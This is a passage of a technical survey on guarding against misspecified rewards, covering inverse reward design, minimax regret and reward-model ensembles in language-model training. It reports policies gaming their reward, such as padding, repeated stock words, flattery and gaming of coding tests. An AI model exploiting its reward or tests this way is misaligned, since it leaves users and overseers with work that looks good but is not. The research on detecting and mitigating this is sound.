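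The planner can use a single worst sample for the whole path or pick the worst sample separately at each step. Suppose one sample gives lava −10 and mud 0, and another gives lava 0 and mud −10. A path that crosses one square of each scores −10 with a single worst sample and −20 if the worst sample is picked at each step. Picking at each step was substantially more reliable in a preliminary comparison. The researchers think this is because each dangerous terrain then needs only one sample that penalizes it, whereas using one sample for the whole path requires a sample that penalizes all of them.

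The number of samples also acts like a radius. If the weight on lava has a standard normal posterior, the lowest of ten draws averages −1.54 and the lowest of a hundred averages −2.51. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more cautious, even though it has no new evidence about lava.

### Why rewards need a common zero

Adding 10 to every score under one reward function does not change which plan that function favours, but it can change the maximin choice.

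| | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 5 | 4 |
| Second candidate | 1 | 3 |
| Second candidate with 10 added | 11 | 13 |

Originally, the lowest score is 1 for C and 3 for D, so maximin selects D. Adding 10 to the second candidate reward function changes the lowest scores to 5 for C and 4 for D, so maximin selects C.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure every reward relative to a reference that scores zero under all candidates. If D is the reference, C scores +1 and −2 under the two candidates, so the planner keeps D. If C is the reference, D scores −1 and +2, so the planner keeps C. The planner abandons the reference only for a plan that is better under every candidate. They tried three references: the robot's starting state, the average features from training, and a measure of how good the other available paths are. The training average worked best, which they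 attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

### Lava that the features cannot represent

They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot using the method with one that followed the written reward function literally, and recorded how often each entered lava.

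In two easy versions, the features identified the terrain directly. One had a lava feature whose weight made no difference in training. The other had two sensors that agreed on every training square, but lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. In both, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the robot that took its reward function literally.

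In two harder versions, each square produced 50 noisy readings that depended on the terrain. The designer's intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When a linear regression on 1,000 examples converted the readings directly into rewards, the results were similar to those in the easy versions. This makes sense because three kinds of terrain leave many combinations of the 50 weights almost unconstrained, so some of the sampled weights penalize readings typical of lava.

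In the other hard version, a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the planner received only these labels. Every method did much worse. If the classifier confidently labels a lava square as a target, every candidate reward function scores it as a target, and drawing more samples can't correct the error.

The robot can also fail to recognize lava as a danger even when it doesn't use a classifier. Suppose it sees only colours, its rewards are linear in colour, and lava's colour is exactly halfway between those of dirt and the target. Every candidate that gives dirt 0.1 and the target 1 must give lava 0.55, so the robot prefers lava to dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if they had encoded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably none of their candidates would have represented the true reward function well. Inverse reward design can supply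 the missing candidate only if the features distinguish the harm from what the designer had in mind.

When the features do distinguish it, the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things like a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that the robot could ask the designer what she wants in such cases. They also note that their model of design errors does not account for systematic biases.

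### What happens to attributes left out of the objective

The robot drives into lava because it doesn't know that lava is bad. A planner can also harm something its objective omits by taking resources away from it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with several attributes that people value. True utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The planner maximizes a continuous function that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

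If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward the reward.

This may be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad. The main theorem gives conditions under which optimization eventually pushes true utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. The compactness condition holds, for example, when every attribute has diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses and some technical conditions are met. Without compactness, there is some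 incomplete objective that a planner can maximize without causing such a loss.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and they start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. A system that maximizes revenue plus engagement may first raise the total to 20, with each attribute at 5. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss is moderate because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The theorem concerns cases in which they can fall much further and free up resources as they fall.

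Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one objective at a time, but their theorem also applies to maximin over a finite list of candidates that depend on the same attributes. The minimum of several continuous, increasing functions is itself continuous and increasing, so the planner is still maximizing an incomplete objective, and adding more candidates with the same omission doesn't help.

Something similar holds for Markov decision processes, where Grand-Clément proves that the maximum and minimum can be taken in either order if the set of rewards is convex and compact. It follows that a maximin policy is also optimal for some weighted average of the candidates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and co-authors that applies to any such stand-in for the true reward function. If the set of available policies is rich enough, and the stand-in is neither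 trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, then some change of policy raises the stand-in's score and lowers the true one. If there are only finitely many policies, some imperfect reward function avoids this problem, except in degenerate cases.

Guarding against every possible effect on the omitted attributes leads to doing nothing. In one version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the planner might lower an omitted attribute by any amount for a tiny gain in one that counts. The designer's maximin choice is then to switch the planner off immediately, which guarantees that utility doesn't change. The designer can guarantee a better outcome if the planner wastes no resources and the designer updates the planner's objective often enough to keep it focused on the attributes that matter most at the time.

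### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider maximin too conservative and use regret instead. A policy's regret under a reward function is how much less value it achieves than the best policy for that function. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. If its largest regret is δ, no other policy is better by more than δ under any reward function in the set.

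Suppose policy E scores 0 under one candidate and 100 under another, while policy F scores 1 under both. Maximin selects F, which scores 1 more than E under the first candidate and 99 less under the second. Minimax regret selects E, whose largest regret is 1. Adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores doesn't change its regrets, but multiplying the scores by 100 also multiplies the regrets by 100, so the candidates still need a common scale.

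Minimax regret has the same weakness as maximin when the candidates all miss the same problem. Plan B has zero regret under all three original candidates, but its true regret is 9. When the true reward function lies outside the hull, the bound on regret rises by up to 2d/(1 − γ), twice as much as the certificate can fall, because the error can both lower the value of the chosen policy and raise that of the best alternative.

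Adding the candidate that penalizes harm makes the largest regret 3 for A and 9 for B, so minimax regret now selects A. But if the planner can randomize, minimax regret selects B a quarter of the time, because that reduces the largest regret to 2.25. Maximin always selects A. Someone who thinks the harm must not happen therefore has reason to be wary of minimax regret.

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the user. They start with a range for each unknown reward and ask whether the reward is above the midpoint. They choose rewards with a wide range that strongly affect either the current policy or the policy that could outperform it by the most. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this reduced the largest possible regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the initial uncertainty remained, because most of it made no difference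 to the decision. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, they asked about 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% when they used maximin to choose the questions.

These results are good for narrowing down a set that contains the truth, as the starting ranges always did in these tests. But a user who answers questions only about listed states and actions cannot mention a harm that the list omits. Minimax regret is also much harder to compute, and Regan and Boutilier's exact method works only for small problems.

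### Newer ways to choose the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build the set from feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and the set contains the rest. They then choose the policy with the lowest worst-case loss, which for planning is regret. The size of that loss indicates whether the designer needs more feedback. Their guarantee assumes that all the feedback is correct. If each of 50 comparisons independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the true reward function has only a 36% chance of remaining in the set. More feedback may therefore shrink the set and lower the computed worst-case loss while making the set less likely to contain the truth.

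Some common training methods guard against a set of reward functions that nobody chose explicitly. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that giving a policy a bonus for spreading its visits across many states is equivalent to protecting it against a particular set of changes to the reward function. The weight on the bonus determines the size of the set. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar equivalences for other bonuses and penalties, including one based on KL divergence.

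*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies regret to the choice of training environments instead of rewards. In its example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 0.5% of mazes and training stops within 1% of the best possible average score, the mouse may learn only to go to the corner. Minimax regret prevents this because an adversary can choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it. The paper proves that a policy within some tolerance of the minimax regret optimum is also within that tolerance of the best average score under any mix of the available mazes. In the experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. These results assume a reliable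 true reward signal in the unusual mazes, so they don't help a designer whose reward function omits something.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow for omissions by not tying the set to a list of features. Their set contains every reward function that has a given correlation ρ with the written one over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as the one already in use. They rescale the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. If the true reward function is in the set, the average reward per step of a new policy exceeds that of the reference policy by at least:

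ρv − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − v²)

Here v is the new policy's average score under the written reward function, and χ² measures how much its visits differ from the reference policy's. With ρ = 0.6 and v = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 if χ² is 1.25, but the bound falls to −0.2 if χ² is 2, so the new policy may be worse. The correlation doesn't limit rewards for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the guarantee covers only policies that avoid those actions.

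Liu and co-authors also tested a version limited to weighted sums of known features. When the evaluation used features of the true reward function that were missing from training, the limited version's performance declined, while the general version lost little. In their pandemic simulation, the written reward function omitted political costs, which had the same weight as infections in the true one. This supports leaving the form of the reward function open when important features may be missing. But they had no principled way of choosing ρ, and their worst-case scores left out runs that reached states and actions the reference policy never visited, which is where the true reward function could differ most from the written one.

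## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply to a patient, so developers of language models train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Each reward model is one guess at what people want, so an ensemble of them, usually three to five, is a finite set of candidate reward functions like those in the previous section.

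### From comparisons to a score that misleads

People read a prompt x with two responses and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response y a score r(x, y), and the standard Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities:

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score affect these probabilities, so the reward models in an ensemble lack the common zero that maximin requires. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

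Developers then use the scores to optimize the language model, called the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses and developers keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead updates the policy's weights to increase the scores, usually with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model.

A thorough enough search for responses that a reward model rates highly will find some whose scores are far too high. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained for 200 steps of 512 responses each. In creative writing, the reward model's score kept rising, while an outside benchmark of story quality peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a counselling task, about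 60% of replies came to start with "Okay", and the benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. It resembles the optimizer's curse, but the policy can also generate new options that exploit the reward model's errors.

### Minimum, average and penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

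| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from five reward models | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 0.5 from all | 2 from all |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Minimum | −3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| True quality | −3 | 0.5 | −3 |

One member's score reflects the flaw in A, which is enough for the minimum and the penalty to rank A below B. C is also flawed, but no member's score reflects this, and every rule ranks C first.

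A version of the certificate argument also applies to the ensemble minimum. If, for each response the policy produces, at least one member does not overrate it, the policy's average minimum score cannot exceed its true average reward. This holds even if the true reward function is not in the ensemble. Response C breaks the condition because every member misses its flaw and overrates it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from the KL penalty described earlier, with the k members in place of recorded outcomes and a price of θ per unit of divergence from equal weights. The worst-case score is:

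−θ log[ (1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/θ) ]

The robust score approaches the mean when θ is large and the minimum when θ is close to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. For response A, it is 0.78 at θ = 10 and −2.60 at θ = 0.25. The variance rule gives −7 at θ = 0.25, which is below every member's score and therefore below any weighted average of them. As with any KL set around a sample, reweighting cannot add what the sample lacks, which here is a sixth reward model that recognizes the flaw in C.

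Hahami and colleagues suggest setting θ equal to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Coste and colleagues found a penalty of 0.01 effective, which would make λ 50. But they used values of λ such as 0.1 and 0.5, so the suggested default looks doubtful. Hahami and colleagues accept that θ and the penalty need not be equal.

### The two founding experiments

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward, because it was cheaper than using human raters. This design came from Leo Gao and co-authors. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The five members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer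 and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

The experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. In 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the remaining decline without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

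These results are encouraging, but the design leaves out an important source of shared error. Human raters may all make the same mistake, whereas in this design the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, and the added mistakes were random.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They evaluated the results with two larger models, a reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, which was not trained on them.

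On summarization, with the largest reward models and best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, according to the larger reward model used for evaluation. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they differed in fine-tuning seed and to 90% when they differed in pretraining seed. Taking the minimum generally did worse than the other rules, while the mean was usually the best or close to it. In the noisy-label runs of Coste and colleagues, by contrast, caution helped.

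Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point. In some runs, the larger reward model's score then fell even as the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more of these declines than the larger reward model's scores, probably because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble.

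Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every member rewarded:

- In a dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

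A list can be a good answer, so the first figure alone doesn't prove harm. But raters had shown no preference for lists, so all the reward models in the ensemble had extrapolated in the same direction without support from the data.

### Why the pretraining seed matters more

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. On summarization, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models differed on unusual responses, about which the comparisons contain little information. On those responses, a reward model depends more on what its network learned in pretraining, and models that share a pretrained network tend to overrate the same things.

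Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by taking the response that one reward model scored highest and scoring it with the others. Models that shared the first model's pretraining rated the response higher than models with different pretraining did, and the gap remained at larger sizes. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Using five pretraining seeds therefore gives each member its own chance errors, whereas five fine-tuning seeds mostly repeat those of one pretraining run. Even with different pretraining seeds, the members have the same architecture, kind of pretraining text and human comparisons, so they can share any error that comes from these.

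Pretraining five networks takes a lot of compute, and several later designs reduce it by sharing more of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three scoring layers performed about as well as three separate reward models over 15 epochs of reinforcement learning. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that train small sets of added weights and others that average the members' weights into one model. It cites a comparison in which the added weights worked better than separate scoring layers. These designs make ensembles practical for larger models, but sharing also limits how much the members' errors can differ.

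### What disagreement cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all members of an ensemble cannot be detected from their scores alone. Suppose all five members give a response a score of 2. Its true quality may be 2, or it may be −3 with every member overrating it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. Finding the error requires outside evidence about quality or an additional assumption.

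The same argument explains why adding members eventually stops helping. If each of J members has an error of variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance:

σ² × [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

If the errors of five reward models each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their mean score has variance 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Raising the correlation to 0.9 increases the variance of the mean's error to 0.92σ² but reduces the average variance among the members' scores from 0.4σ² to 0.08σ², so the ensemble looks more certain even though its mean is less accurate.

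Afrin and Shihab tested combinations of five judges on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Selecting by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct solution for 10% of 120 test problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. Across the possible combinations, five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than one. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty clearly beat the mean. These results offer modest support for ensembles, since they come from one task and a model that was right only 3% of the time.

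They also bound how much the winning score overstates quality when the errors have light tails. The bound grows with √(log K), where K is the number of responses searched, so increasing K from 32 to 12,500 raises it by only about 65%. If quality and error are independent and normal, the winner's true quality keeps rising with K, but more slowly than its score. Quality can fall only if errors dominate among the highest scores or the search moves to responses with larger errors. Reinforcement learning can cause that move, so good results with best-of-n selection are weak evidence about long training runs.

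### Training on responses that the model overrates

Instead of penalizing disagreement, developers can use it to find a reward model's mistakes and correct them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Train an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low.
2. Keep the responses on which the two disagree unusually strongly.
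3. Pair each with an ordinary response, labelled as the better one, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons.
4. Retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges assessed 50 pairs of responses for each model. They agreed that the attacking response was worse in all of the pairs for one model and in 83% and 79% for the other two. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

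After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. In the experiment with human comparisons, the policy trained with an ordinary reward model peaked at about 80 steps. With the retrained model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. Training was also more stable than when the reward was an ensemble's mean, or that mean minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. In the synthetic version of the experiment, the best quality reached during training improved only slightly, so the main gain was a later and smaller decline. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

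Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on the attacking responses (−0.70). Penalizing disagreement may therefore add noise to the scores of ordinary responses, even though extreme disagreement is a useful warning of low quality. The attack also depends on disagreement, so it can miss responses that all the reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

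*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the starting model and did better according to a language-model judge. Results did not differ significantly between medium and high strengths of adversarial training, although the high-strength reward model was less accurate on held-out comparisons than one trained without it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector on the reward model's internal activity while an attacking policy searches for weaknesses. It reports less flattery, padding and gaming of coding tests than with competing methods, with no loss of task performance. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also helped against others, which is useful because developers can't list every exploit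 in advance.

Judging these methods with language models is risky because a judge that overlooks the same flaws as the reward model will miss some of the overoptimization. For the reward model with the 83% attack rate, the language model Llama 405B recognized the attacking response as worse in only 24% of cases.

### KL and Wasserstein sets around the comparisons

The same mathematics can guard against errors in the comparisons themselves. Most of this work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its margin m measures how much more the policy favors the preferred response over the rejected one than the starting model did. The loss for each comparison is log(1 + exp(−m)), which always falls as m grows.

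*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) places KL and Wasserstein sets around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Only the Wasserstein version allows for comparisons missing from the data. *TPO* (2026) guards simultaneously against changes in group, flipped labels and altered prompts.

The treatment of flipped labels is easy to work out. Flipping a label raises the loss by exactly m when m is positive. If the adversary may flip a share ε of the labels, the worst-case loss is therefore:

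log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε × max(m, 0)

For ε below one half, this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 when ε is 10%. Raising the margin past that point increases the loss, whereas in ordinary DPO a higher margin always reduces it. This limits how strongly the policy favors the preferred response in any one comparison.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response. It allows any probability p with (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) at most ρ. With ρ = 0.04, an estimate of 60% can fall to about 50%, but an estimate of 99% can fall only to 97%. The method therefore allows for the largest errors where raters are divided, and gives little protection against a mistake that nearly all raters make.

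The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists related limits: labels may be systematically wrong, the Wasserstein distance may not match what people regard as similar, and caution can reduce average performance. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Afrin and Shihab cite measurements of it in direct methods such as DPO.

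### Uncertain data and uncertain values

Suppose 60% of raters prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns to score detailed answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With enough comparisons, every member of an ensemble learns nearly the same difference, so the members barely disagree. The raters still have different preferences, and more comparisons cannot determine whose should count.

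An ensemble trained on pooled data represents uncertainty about what the average rater would choose. Representing a conflict between two groups of raters would require a separate reward model for each group, with scores on a common scale. Taking the lower of the two scores would then favour answers acceptable to both groups. Robust DPO can cover changes in the mix of groups, as group DRO does for classifiers, but it needs group labels from outside the comparison data.

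By flipping labels in their experiment, Coste and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as random error. They report that human raters typically agree in 60–75% of cases. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely carelessness, but some probably reflects real differences in what people value, and a method that averages away noise will average away minority preferences too.

Raters can also agree on something they would reject if they knew more. For example, they may all prefer a confident wrong answer because none of them can check it. The comparisons then contain no sign of the error, and a larger ensemble or a wider ambiguity set around the data would not correct it.

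### How much a delay is worth

On the optimistic reading, ensembles and adversarial training only have to postpone overoptimization until the policy is good enough. Coste and colleagues' results with 12,500 candidates and 3,000 training steps support this, as do the two to three times longer runs of Bukharin and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles improved results even where some shared errors remained.

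The pessimistic reading is that correcting the errors on which members differ leaves the errors they share for further training to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues' lists and doubled summaries are the most direct evidence, because they appeared in policies trained against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. Baldo and colleagues retrained a single reward model on the exploits they had discovered, and reward hacking still occurred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that updating the reward model alongside the policy may only lead both to a less visible form of hacking.

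Both readings fit the experiments because they concern different errors. An ensemble can delay failure considerably if most errors come from random seeds and noisy labels, but only slightly if they come from the raters or from what all the networks learned. The original experiments used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't show which errors dominate in today's much larger models. A better test would train against a varied ensemble well past the point where a single reward model fails, and have people judge the results.

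Baldo and colleagues' own remedy uses information from outside the reward model. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 of the policy's responses and writes a penalty for any suspicious habit that the reward model seems to reward. After 200 steps, the counselling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the writing score was 60.5 instead of 54.8. This second model can also miss problems, but not necessarily the same ones as the reward model.

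Stopping unpenalized training when quality peaked would have closed a little over half of the gap, in both tasks, between the final score without penalties and the best score with them. The best scores during training were 3.69 and 58.9 without penalties, and 3.92 and 62.1 with them. But finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward model, whose score was still rising when quality began to fall.
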